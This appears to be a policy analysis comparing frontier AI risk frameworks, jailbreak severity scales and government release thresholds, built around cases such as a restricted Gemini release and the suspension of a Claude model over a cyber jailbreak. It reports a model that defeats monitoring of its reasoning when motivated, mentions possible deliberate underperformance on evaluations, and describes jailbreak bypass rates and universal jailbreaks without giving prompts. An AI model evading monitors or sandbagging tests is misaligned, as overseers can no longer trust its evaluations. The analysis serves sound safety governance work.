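According to a model card excerpt reproduced by ConductAtlas, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, and both models reached the cyber alert threshold. Google judged that neither model helped attackers enough to reach the CCL. It responded to the newer model by continuing to deploy safeguards against cyber misuse.

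The alert led Google to keep cyber safeguards in place for a model that it considered below the CCL. But the alert did not distinguish Gemini 3.1 Pro from its predecessor, because both had crossed the threshold even though Gemini 3.1 Pro was closer to the CCL. Google would need to add a second alert threshold, or publish an estimate of each model's distance from the CCL, to show outsiders this difference.

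### Gemini 4 Argon and its restricted release

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company withheld the model from the public and gave it only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to keep it away from hackers. These experts belong to Google's Fairwind Program. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google planned to give them and its internal teams a version without cyber guardrails. It planned to release the model next to paid API customers and Google AI Ultra subscribers, and then more widely.

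The company did not tie these restrictions to a CCL in the statements reported by Help Net Security and The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. It said that capabilities as advanced as Argon's required a phased release, and that it was still adjusting the guardrails with feedback from early testers. It was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models.

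The levels appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026. In its summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google writes that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". These are the CCLs for cyberattack and for weapons (the latter because of biological information), and the TCL for stealth and situational awareness.

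This wording is weaker than OpenAI's statement about Astra in August. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, whereas Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching its CCLs. Google's framework does not define "approaching" as a category. If the word means that Argon passed the alert thresholds, Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done so in cybersecurity. If it means that Argon may have reached the CCLs, Google should have prepared safety cases before releasing the model widely. Mowshowitz calls the way the report sets out its thresholds sloppy and confusing.

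The restricted release doesn't settle whether Argon reached the cyber CCL. Google considers the scale of a release when it assesses the remaining risk, so it could accept releasing a model at the CCL to a few hundred vetted defenders but not to the public. Google could also restrict a model below the CCL as a precaution. The framework lets it skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the risk. The safety report describes the Fairwind Program among Argon's safeguards, in a different chapter from the capability assessments.

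Argon's behaviour in tests makes its position relative to the thresholds less certain. Mowshowitz reports that the model is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier Gemini models, and that it can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, although doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. Any margin below a CCL would therefore have to allow for deliberate underperformance as well as progress between assessments.

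Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. That would keep Argon below the acceleration CCL, which requires a substantial speed-up to have happened already.

Outsiders can do little to challenge these decisions. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the TCLs and the stronger security standard but finds the framework too dependent on internal judgement and its governance section thin. That section is a single paragraph about legal, compliance and safety reviews. Elsewhere, Google says "the appropriate governance function" approves a release but does not identify it.

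### NVIDIA's model risk score

NVIDIA publishes its cut-offs and states who must approve what. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that NVIDIA has applied since August 2025, and no newer edition appears to have replaced it. METR counts it among the twelve frontier safety policies it compared, although NVIDIA built the procedure for all its AI products, including warehouse cameras and translation software.

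During the design phase, NVIDIA scores each model on three attributes and uses the highest score as its model risk (MR) score, which ranges from 1 to 5. The table shows Simkin and colleagues' examples for each attribute.

| Attribute | MR1 | MR2 | MR3 | MR4 | MR5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Defence and security | – |
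| Capabilities | Object detection, clustering, recommendations, translation | Text generation, image or speech synthesis, visual reasoning | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Many undefined capabilities |
| Autonomy | Answers requests through an interface | Deterministic agent | Non-deterministic agent | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Autonomous agent that acts without user approval |

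At MR1 and MR2, engineers only have to document their evaluation results. At MR3, they must also document their safeguards and review them periodically. An MR4 model needs a detailed risk assessment and approval from the business unit's leader. For MR5, an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, must approve the assessment.

Simkin and colleagues use the example of a product whose intended use changes from transport to defence. Suppose the product is an object detector (scored 1 for capabilities) that works as a deterministic agent (2 for autonomy). Its use score for transport is 3, which makes it MR3, so its engineers can document their own work. Changing the use to defence raises that score to 4 and makes the same software MR4, which needs a business leader's approval before release. An average of the three scores would rise only from 2 to 2.33.

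The attributes can also produce odd rankings. An agent that orders stock for a shop without human approval would be MR5 because of its autonomy. A molecule-discovery model with no intended industry, available through an ordinary interface, would be MR3, even though it could be far more useful to someone developing a chemical weapon. Simkin and colleagues note that their list of examples is not exhaustive, and NVIDIA can require parts of the detailed assessment for lower scores, so reviewers might still catch the problem. But under the published rules, nobody outside the engineering team would have to approve the molecule model.

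Ordinary safeguards don't lower the MR score. A perception system for automated vehicles stays at MR3 even if it works perfectly and has backups. NVIDIA can lower a score by restricting the model's intended use. It could reduce an MR5 model to MR4 by testing it under well-defined conditions and then using technical controls to prevent its use outside them.

Restrictions of this kind are hard to maintain for a model that anyone can download. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that NVIDIA has fewer ways to reduce the risks of downloadable models, and many of its models are open. They also wrote in 2025 that NVIDIA was not developing frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. NVIDIA (2026) describes Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight language model released in June, as "frontier-scale", which may refer only to its size. Still, an assessor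 could rate a general-purpose language model MR2 by counting it as text generation, MR4 by counting its many abilities as distinct, or MR5 by counting them as undefined.

### Scoring individual hazards

NVIDIA's detailed assessment gives each hazard a second score, which runs from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The frequency score ranges from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. Each of the other four factors gets 0.5, 1 or 2 points, with more points for hazards that last longer, appear faster, or are harder to detect or predict. After choosing safeguards, the team recalculates the score to see how much risk remains.

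Simkin and colleagues illustrate this with disinformation that a model produces in response to adversarial prompts. The initial score is 49. The team blocks toxic prompts to make the hazard less frequent, limits the rate of requests to slow its onset, and adds a hidden watermark to make the output easier to detect. After these measures, the remaining risk is 5.

The formula cannot produce a score of 49. The closest possible scores are 48 below it and 64 above it. A frequent, permanent and instantaneous hazard that is latent and occurs uniformly scores 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) = 48. If safeguards make the hazard very unlikely, gradual, and hard to detect rather than latent, the score falls to 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 5. This reduction requires the team to believe that the safeguards lower the frequency from the highest category to the lowest.

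More seriously, the formula bases severity only on duration and speed of onset, with no term for how many people are hurt. A very unlikely disaster that is sudden, permanent, latent and random scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. A common fault with middling values for everything else also scores 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, even if the disaster would kill thousands of people and the fault would only annoy people. The formula may be useful for comparing similar hazards within one product, but it is a poor way to decide whether to release a model that might help someone build a weapon.

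NVIDIA seems to use the hazard scores mainly for comparison. Simkin and colleagues consider an exact individual score less informative than the relative risk across models, and they do not set a maximum remaining score for any MR level. They suggest benchmarks for frontier risks, such as WMDP, a question set used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, but give no pass marks. The only strict cut-offs in the procedure are therefore those between MR levels, which NVIDIA assigns from a description of the product before anyone has tested the finished model.

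### Shanghai AI Laboratory's zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory uses two lines for each type of risk. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a risk that the laboratory considers intolerable. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for routine deployment with continued monitoring. A model between the two lines is in the yellow zone and needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

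Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 assessment covered seven areas, and no model crossed a red line. All models stayed below the yellow line, in the green zone, for cyberattack, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because they could effectively influence people. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, but it wanted more detailed threat modelling before drawing a conclusion.

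The persuasion result would have had different consequences under other companies' frameworks. OpenAI's no longer tracks persuasion. Google has a CCL for manipulation, but describes it as exploratory and sets it at severe harm, a much higher standard than being able to influence people.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., February 2026) updated the laboratory's tests in five of the seven areas. It covered 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and several leading Chinese models. For cyberattack, hacking challenges tested how much a model could help a person, and 32 simulated environments tested whether it could carry out an attack alone. In the challenges, models quickly solved tasks of low to medium difficulty but consistently failed those that required long-term planning or complex reverse engineering. They tended to succeed on the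 first try or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own mistakes.

These findings went out of date quickly. Liu and colleagues included only models available by 31 January 2026. In April, Anthropic gave partners Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. That attack requires the kind of planning that the earlier models lacked. A green rating for cyberattack on the models the laboratory tested offers little assurance about later ones.

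Liu and colleagues found that recent reasoning models were considerably more persuasive than earlier generations. They also developed a training method that reduced opinion-shift scores, which measure how far a conversation changes someone's views, by up to 62.36% without weakening general abilities. The method appears to make models harder to persuade, which could help protect an AI agent from manipulation by another AI. It would not make a persuasive model less able to influence people, so it would not move that model from yellow to green.

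Liu and colleagues' deception experiments also give a reason to keep a wide margin below any line. When only 1–5% of the training data was flawed, the model became dishonest in unrelated areas. Seven of their 13 models have open weights, so anyone with enough computing power can train them further. A model that the laboratory rated green could behave quite differently after someone else retrained it.

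### Just below the line

Under Google's framework, a model just below a CCL should already have crossed the alert threshold, and Google must then examine the model and draw up a response plan. Google has not published how far below the CCL this threshold sits, and Gemini models have stayed between the two for more than one generation.

NVIDIA has no warning margin. It treats all agents at MR3 alike, from simple tools to almost autonomous agents, then requires both a detailed assessment and a manager's approval at MR4. Much therefore depends on how the assessor describes the product. A team can approve its own work if it calls the software a "non-deterministic agent", but not if it calls similar software an "autonomous agent with human oversight". NVIDIA does reassess products when their components, use or operating conditions change significantly, and it must apply any new requirements before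 releasing the updated version.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's entire yellow zone is a warning margin. A model just below the red line would already need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, whereas Google would decide case by case how to respond. But a model that has barely crossed the yellow line gets the same rating, and the zone is too broad for the rating to show how urgently a developer should act. The laboratory also cannot enforce the response. Other organisations developed all 13 models in the 2026 tests, and for the seven with open weights, a yellow rating would come too late for controlled deployment.

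## The Claude Fable 5 suspension and the scales for rating jailbreaks

Fable 5's public release depended on its classifiers. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one failure of those classifiers was, and Anthropic had to take the model offline. Anthropic and later the Frontier Model Forum drafted scales for rating such failures.

Definitions of a jailbreak differ on whether the user must intend to get around a model's safeguards, and that difference mattered in this case. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* defines a jailbreak as user input "intended to circumvent safety constraints". Under Microsoft's definition, given in Kumari's *Explained*, a jailbreak is a technique that causes safeguards to fail. If a programmer makes an innocent request and gets help that the model should have refused, that is a jailbreak under Microsoft's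 definition but not under MLCommons'.

### Offline for almost three weeks

After the June launch, researchers at Amazon got cyber help from Fable 5 that its safeguards seemed meant to block, and the government received a report of this. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied both inside and outside the United States, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

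Anthropic decided that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that checked every minute whether Fable 5 still responded, and lost access at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Anthropic announced Fable 5's return on 30 June, and Quartz (2026) covered the lifting of the controls on 1 July. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the model was back worldwide by 3 July.

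### The dispute over severity

Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company said the government's letter contained no details of the national security concern. Anthropic had watched a demonstration in which the technique identified a few simple, known software flaws. It found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws without any bypass, and it called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, also said other models had the capability. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, disagreed.

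Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read a copy of the White House's report that Anthropic had shared with her. She said she was not paid for her opinion. She thought Fable 5 had helped people repair insecure code, as a good defensive tool should. In her view, Anthropic could not remove that ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

There is still a reasonable argument on the government's side, because a demonstration shows only the least that a technique can do. The researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws, which makes sense because they could check the answers, but an attacker would use the technique on software whose flaws nobody had found. If Fable 5 was better than its rivals at that harder task, the technique might have given an attacker something that GPT-5.5 could not, even though GPT-5.5 could find the easy flaws. Testing this would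 require trying the technique on much harder code and comparing the results with what other models manage without it.

Severity may not have been the only consideration. Willison quotes an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the outcome might simply depend on a change of attitude that would stop people feeling dismissed.

### What Fable 5 should block

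After the redeployment, Anthropic explained how it had intended the safeguards to work. Its classifiers sort cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, destructive sabotage, theft of data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
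| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing simple or known flaws, responding to an attack | Allow, apart from occasional errors |

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it considers harmless or nearly harmless. It calls this range of requests the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A request has to look clearly safe to be allowed, so fewer dangerous requests get through.

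If Anthropic's account of the June finding is right, the researchers had only got into the safety margin. They obtained help that the classifiers were blocking but that was of a kind Anthropic would have preferred to allow. A wider margin makes such bypasses more common because the classifiers block more harmless requests. Counting jailbreaks is therefore a poor way to compare safeguards, since a cautious developer could have more of them than a careless one, with less harm from each.

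### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July. According to Quartz, it was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, the programme through which it had first shared Mythos Preview. The five levels are CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each were four times as serious, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a CJS-1.

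The level depends on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | No meaningful gain | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
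| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Much effort and skill with language models | Little of either, because the model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

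Two of these, capability gain and ease of weaponization, are easy to confuse. The first concerns expertise in hacking, and the second concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak could replace an expert hacker's skills and still be usable only by someone unusually skilled at prompting.

Output quality counts towards capability gain. If the model produces twenty supposed attacks and only two work, the attacker needs enough expertise to tell which two. The jailbreak was meant to replace that expertise, so it gets a lower score.

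Capability gain runs from 0 to 4. Press accounts give a range of 0 to 2 for each of the other three axes, which would make the highest total 10. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines an initial level.

Mitchell describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A prompt that produces a harmless example of SQL injection, a standard attack on databases, is CJS-0 because the same example appears in common tutorials.

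An assessor may raise the initial level but not lower it. Anthropic lists three possible reasons for raising it. The jailbreak may have produced something serious enough on its own to need a response, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. There may be no quick way to fix the jailbreak. Or it may combine with other known jailbreaks to create a much greater risk.

This rule is a sensible precaution, since a developer that rates jailbreaks of its own products would benefit from low ratings. But it applies only after the axes have been scored, and those scores also require judgement. A developer that wanted a low rating could get one without overriding the total by scoring the capability gain as zero, which ends the scoring.

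### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates why timing matters with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a logging tool that many Java programs use. Researchers discovered it in December 2021, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology rated its severity 10 out of 10 (Beraud, 2024).

A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell can receive different ratings for essentially the same output, depending on what other tools can find. In Anthropic's examples set in December 2021, no other tool or model can find the flaw, so the jailbreak gives an attacker something new and gets a serious rating. In the present-day example, every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

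The flaw is still rated 10 out of 10, because a computer running the old version of Log4j is as vulnerable as before. The CJS rating falls because it measures only what the jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have.

The baseline can move quickly. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it believed no other model could autonomously build sophisticated exploits from beginning to end. Trusted defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which anyone could download, was also strong at building complete exploits.

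GLM-5.3 has safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. Even at 64%, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu AI, so outside evidence is useful. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published its own assessment on 17 September and ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

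In July, a jailbreak that unlocked exploit-building in Fable 5 would have added a great deal to what attackers could do. By October, it would have added only the difference between what Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 could do. Its rating would have fallen even though attackers as a group were better equipped, so a low CJS level does not show that the overall danger is low. Because the rating depends on what attackers can already do with other models, one developer's weak safeguards can also make failures at every other developer appear less severe, much as they could under OpenAI's clause on lowering its own requirements.

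The baseline needs a clearer definition too. In June, Anthropic compared Fable 5 with models that could do the task without a bypass. GLM-5.3 may need a bypass, although an easy one, and running it takes powerful hardware. An assessor who counted GLM-5.3 as an existing tool could give a Fable jailbreak a gain of zero, while one who thought most criminals couldn't use GLM-5.3 could give the same jailbreak a 2 or 3.

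The classifiers also depend on the baseline. Finding a particular flaw is high-risk if other widely available models can't find it and low-risk if they can, so Anthropic should relax its blocks as its rivals improve. A rating would therefore mean little without a date, and anyone relying on an old one would need to check it first.

### What adding the scores does

This example scores two invented jailbreaks using the ranges from the press accounts. Jailbreak A gives attackers only a little help, but it works for almost any task, is easy to use and is public. Its total is 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7. Jailbreak B gives expert-level help in attacking a single flaw, takes great skill to use, and is known only to the researcher who reported it. Its total is 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4. If a cutoff between two levels falls between those totals, A gets the higher rating.

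The exact ranges are not critical. A outscores B whenever the highest scores on the three other axes add up to more than 3.

This ranking is defensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because people can already use A, while B is secret. But a developer deciding whether to keep a model on the market might worry more about B, since it could leak. If B became public, its discoverability score would rise from 0 to 2 and its total to 6, still below A's. An assessor could use discretion to raise B's rating, particularly if the flaw were new and in widely used software, but the rating would then no longer come from the formula.

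Adding the scores is less arbitrary if they work like logarithms, as Anthropic's description of the levels suggests. Each extra point would then multiply the risk. If every point doubled it, A would be eight times as dangerous as B because it scores three points more. Whether that is plausible depends on the flaw and the attackers. The sum also assumes that one point for being easy to find counts as much as one point for making an attacker more capable.

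The stop at zero causes a different problem. A jailbreak with full marks on the other three axes goes from CJS-0 to a total of 7 when its gain changes from 0 to 1. A one-point disagreement about gain can therefore matter more than a two-point disagreement about any other axis. Anthropic and its critics in the government disagreed about whether there was any gain.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

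In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which is close to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, that the company had helped to write the framework. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

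The Forum uses two axes to describe severity (capability gain and capability scope) and two to describe likelihood (ease of deployment and ease of discovery). Each axis runs from 0 to 3, and the final rating runs from low to critical.

The definitions are fairly concrete. A jailbreak scores 0 for scope if it works for only one action or target, and 3 if it works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without being redesigned. It scores 0 for deployment if a knowledgeable person has to steer the model throughout, and 3 if a novice can start an automated attack with little effort. It scores 0 for discovery if finding the technique takes very large amounts of computing power, privileged access or special infrastructure, and 3 if anyone can look it up.

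Capability gain matters more than the other axes because it sets both a floor and a ceiling on the rating. Jailbreak A from the earlier example would score 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10 out of 12, and B would score 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 3. If the limits work as their names imply, A's small gain would keep its rating down and B's large gain would keep its rating up. Anthropic can correct B's rating only through an assessor's discretion, and it can't correct A's because discretion can't lower a result.

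Scoring the June finding on each scale shows how the scales compare on a real case. The scores below are rough estimates based on the public accounts, and neither Anthropic nor the Forum has endorsed them.

| Axis | What the public accounts indicate | Anthropic (0–4 for gain, 0–2 for the rest) | Forum (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Disputed | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Breadth or scope | Several flaws, but one kind of task | 1 | 1 |
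| Ease of use | Several manual steps by specialists | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of discovery | Described in the press by 16 June | 2 | 3 |
| Result if gain is 0 | – | CJS-0 | Lowest rating |
| Result if gain is 1 | – | 4 out of 10 | 5 out of 12, with gain as a ceiling |

If Anthropic was right that other models could do the same work, the finding gets the lowest rating on both scales. If the gain was 1, the Forum's ceiling should still keep the rating fairly low, but Anthropic's total would rise to 4. Half of that total would come from press coverage of the dispute, because discoverability would have scored close to 0 on 12 June, when the technique was still confidential.

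The scales would not have settled the argument, because the government and Anthropic could still have scored gain differently. But the scales might have narrowed the argument to a question a neutral laboratory could test. That would have been better than a letter without details and a public statement in reply.

The Forum's definition of capability gain has its own weakness, because the scale uses two different baselines. A score of 0 means that the jailbreak offers no improvement on existing models and tools, while a score of 3 means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. A complete jailbreak of a model well behind the frontier could meet both descriptions. The Forum presumably wants a 0 in that case, since it considers a jailbreak without added capability outside the purpose of the rating. A complete jailbreak of a model slightly better than its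 rivals would be harder to score, because it could be a 3 compared with the unprotected model but a 1 compared with what attackers already have. Under Anthropic's wording, it would get a high score only if the output were valuable to experts.

The Forum stresses that a zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless. Developers should still deal with it through their usage policies and ordinary security practices. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals can already buy such attacks, so a jailbreak that provides one adds little, but the attack would still harm the website's owner.

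### A score without a baseline

0DIN, which runs a bug bounty programme for AI systems, uses a formula with no term for what attackers can already do. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, the score runs from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested developers whose models are vulnerable, and BM is the share of tested models that are vulnerable. RT, for retargetability, is the share of forbidden subjects on which the technique works, and it is 0 if the technique works on only one kind of content. FD, for fidelity, is the average quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 developers, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with an output quality of 80%, scores 6.95.

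0DIN's and Anthropic's methods can rank the same two jailbreaks in opposite orders. A jailbreak that works on every model and subject but produces only what anyone could find in a textbook, with 80% accuracy, would score 10 × (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.3 + 0.24) = 9.4 on 0DIN's scale and CJS-0 on Anthropic's. A jailbreak that works on a single frontier model and unlocks only cyberattacks that no other tool can carry out would score about 3.5 on 0DIN's scale, if 0DIN tested 31 models from 5 developers and the output were perfect. Anthropic would give it the maximum of 4 for gain alone.

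0DIN's method has practical advantages. An assessor can calculate the score from test results without knowing what criminals have access to or arguing about which models count as widely available. The score also doesn't change when a rival releases a stronger model, until 0DIN changes its tests. Unlike the other scales, it accounts for how many developers a technique affects, which matters because a technique that works against five developers' models is harder to deal with than one that a single company can patch.

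0DIN makes a small allowance for weak safeguards by excluding from its programme any technique that works only on models from xAI, Mistral and Cohere, which it considers too prone to breaking their own content rules. This rule takes into account how hard a jailbreak was to achieve, but not how dangerous the output is.

The difference matters less given how 0DIN uses the score. 0DIN receives hundreds of submissions a month and needs to sort them and decide which deserve a reward. A bounty programme can reasonably pay for an ingenious technique that works everywhere, even if the first thing it unlocks is harmless. A developer or government deciding whether to withdraw a model needs to know what an attacker gains from the technique, which 0DIN's score doesn't measure.

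### Could a rating decide a release?

Members of the Frontier Model Forum add safeguards once a model crosses a cyber threshold, and a severe jailbreak is evidence that those safeguards are inadequate. A developer could therefore delay a public release while a CJS-3 jailbreak was unfixed, or withdraw a model after a CJS-4 jailbreak that it couldn't fix quickly. A rating could also help the developer decide whether to widen a safety margin, or whether to offer a model only to verified users.

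Anthropic's draft does not appear to attach any of these responses to a level, so the CJS levels are not yet bands like OpenAI's High and Critical. Anthropic presents the scale as a common language for developers and governments. It also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) says reports to the programme are rated on this scale, which is the same kind of sorting that 0DIN does.

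No release decision appears to have depended on any of these scores so far. The government issued its order before Anthropic had published a scale, and Anthropic proposed the scale when it brought Fable 5 back. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says the proposal matters mainly because AI developers have now seen the need for common severity ratings, as people who manage software vulnerabilities did years ago.

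The scales would need some changes before developers could use them in release decisions. Trusted testers keep the jailbreaks they find confidential, so every finding would score 0 for discoverability when the developer made its decision. A jailbreak that scored 3 for gain, 2 for breadth and 1 for ease of weaponization would total 6 in the developer's test report and 8 once somebody published it. A cautious developer would score discoverability as if the technique were already public. It could also get more useful findings by letting outsiders test earlier. Anthropic has promised designated government partners wider early access to models that substantially advance capabilities, according to Quartz.

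A severity rating also describes a single known jailbreak, not how many others exist. A model with no serious findings may be well protected, or few people may have tried to break it. Results from repeated attacks under standard conditions, as in Gray Swan's tracker or the benchmark MLCommons is developing, are better evidence of how well safeguards resist jailbreaks in general.

Such tests are likely to find a jailbreak. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as a technique that reliably gets a model to break its rules whatever the request. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published by AI Frontiers, reports research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. Another universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. A government that suspended every model with a known jailbreak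 would suspend much of the industry, including models more exposed than Fable 5 was in June. If regulators are going to act on jailbreaks, they need a way to tell which ones are serious. Both draft scales depend on an estimate of capability gain, which the developer currently makes about its own model.

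## Government thresholds in the United States and the European Union

Ten days before the US government restricted Fable 5, President Donald Trump signed an order to create a federal threshold for AI models with advanced cyber capabilities. The test behind that threshold is classified, and developers take part voluntarily. The European Union instead sets a public threshold for training compute, and developers whose models exceed it have legal duties. Of two American proposals made in late 2026, one would sort models into hazard levels, and the other would let a court stop a model that was about to cause deaths or damage on a large scale.

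### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave a group of agencies, including the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber defence agency, 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that designation after consulting other officials, and the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

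The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and they can jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive it early, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage. A developer that gave the government access on 1 March could release the model to partners on 31 March and to the public two weeks later, on 14 April, 44 days after the government first had access.

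Designation leads only to early access for the government and its chosen partners. Unlike OpenAI's High and Critical levels, it does not trigger any particular safeguards, and the order states that section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The threshold covers only cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

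The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order never defines a covered frontier model. It also warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would also make those systems a more attractive target for attackers.

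### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed in early August that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the text.

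The main public information about the scheme's scope comes from unnamed sources. Semafor cites a Politico report that the reviews would cover only the top-tier products of US developers and exempt lower-cost software. A price exemption would be odd alongside a capability threshold, because a cheap model that scores below the threshold doesn't need an exemption, and one that scores above it is the kind of model the benchmark is meant to identify. Limiting reviews to US developers would also leave out Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, which is strong at building exploits, although a voluntary American scheme could hardly have compelled a Chinese company to take part.

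The framework's text was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner notes that outsiders still did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Astra before its release. The White House does not appear to have published the framework by early December.

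### The gated release of GPT-5.6

The government influenced a major release before the framework was ready. On 26 June, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said the government had asked for this limited preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the request bad news because the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts these events.

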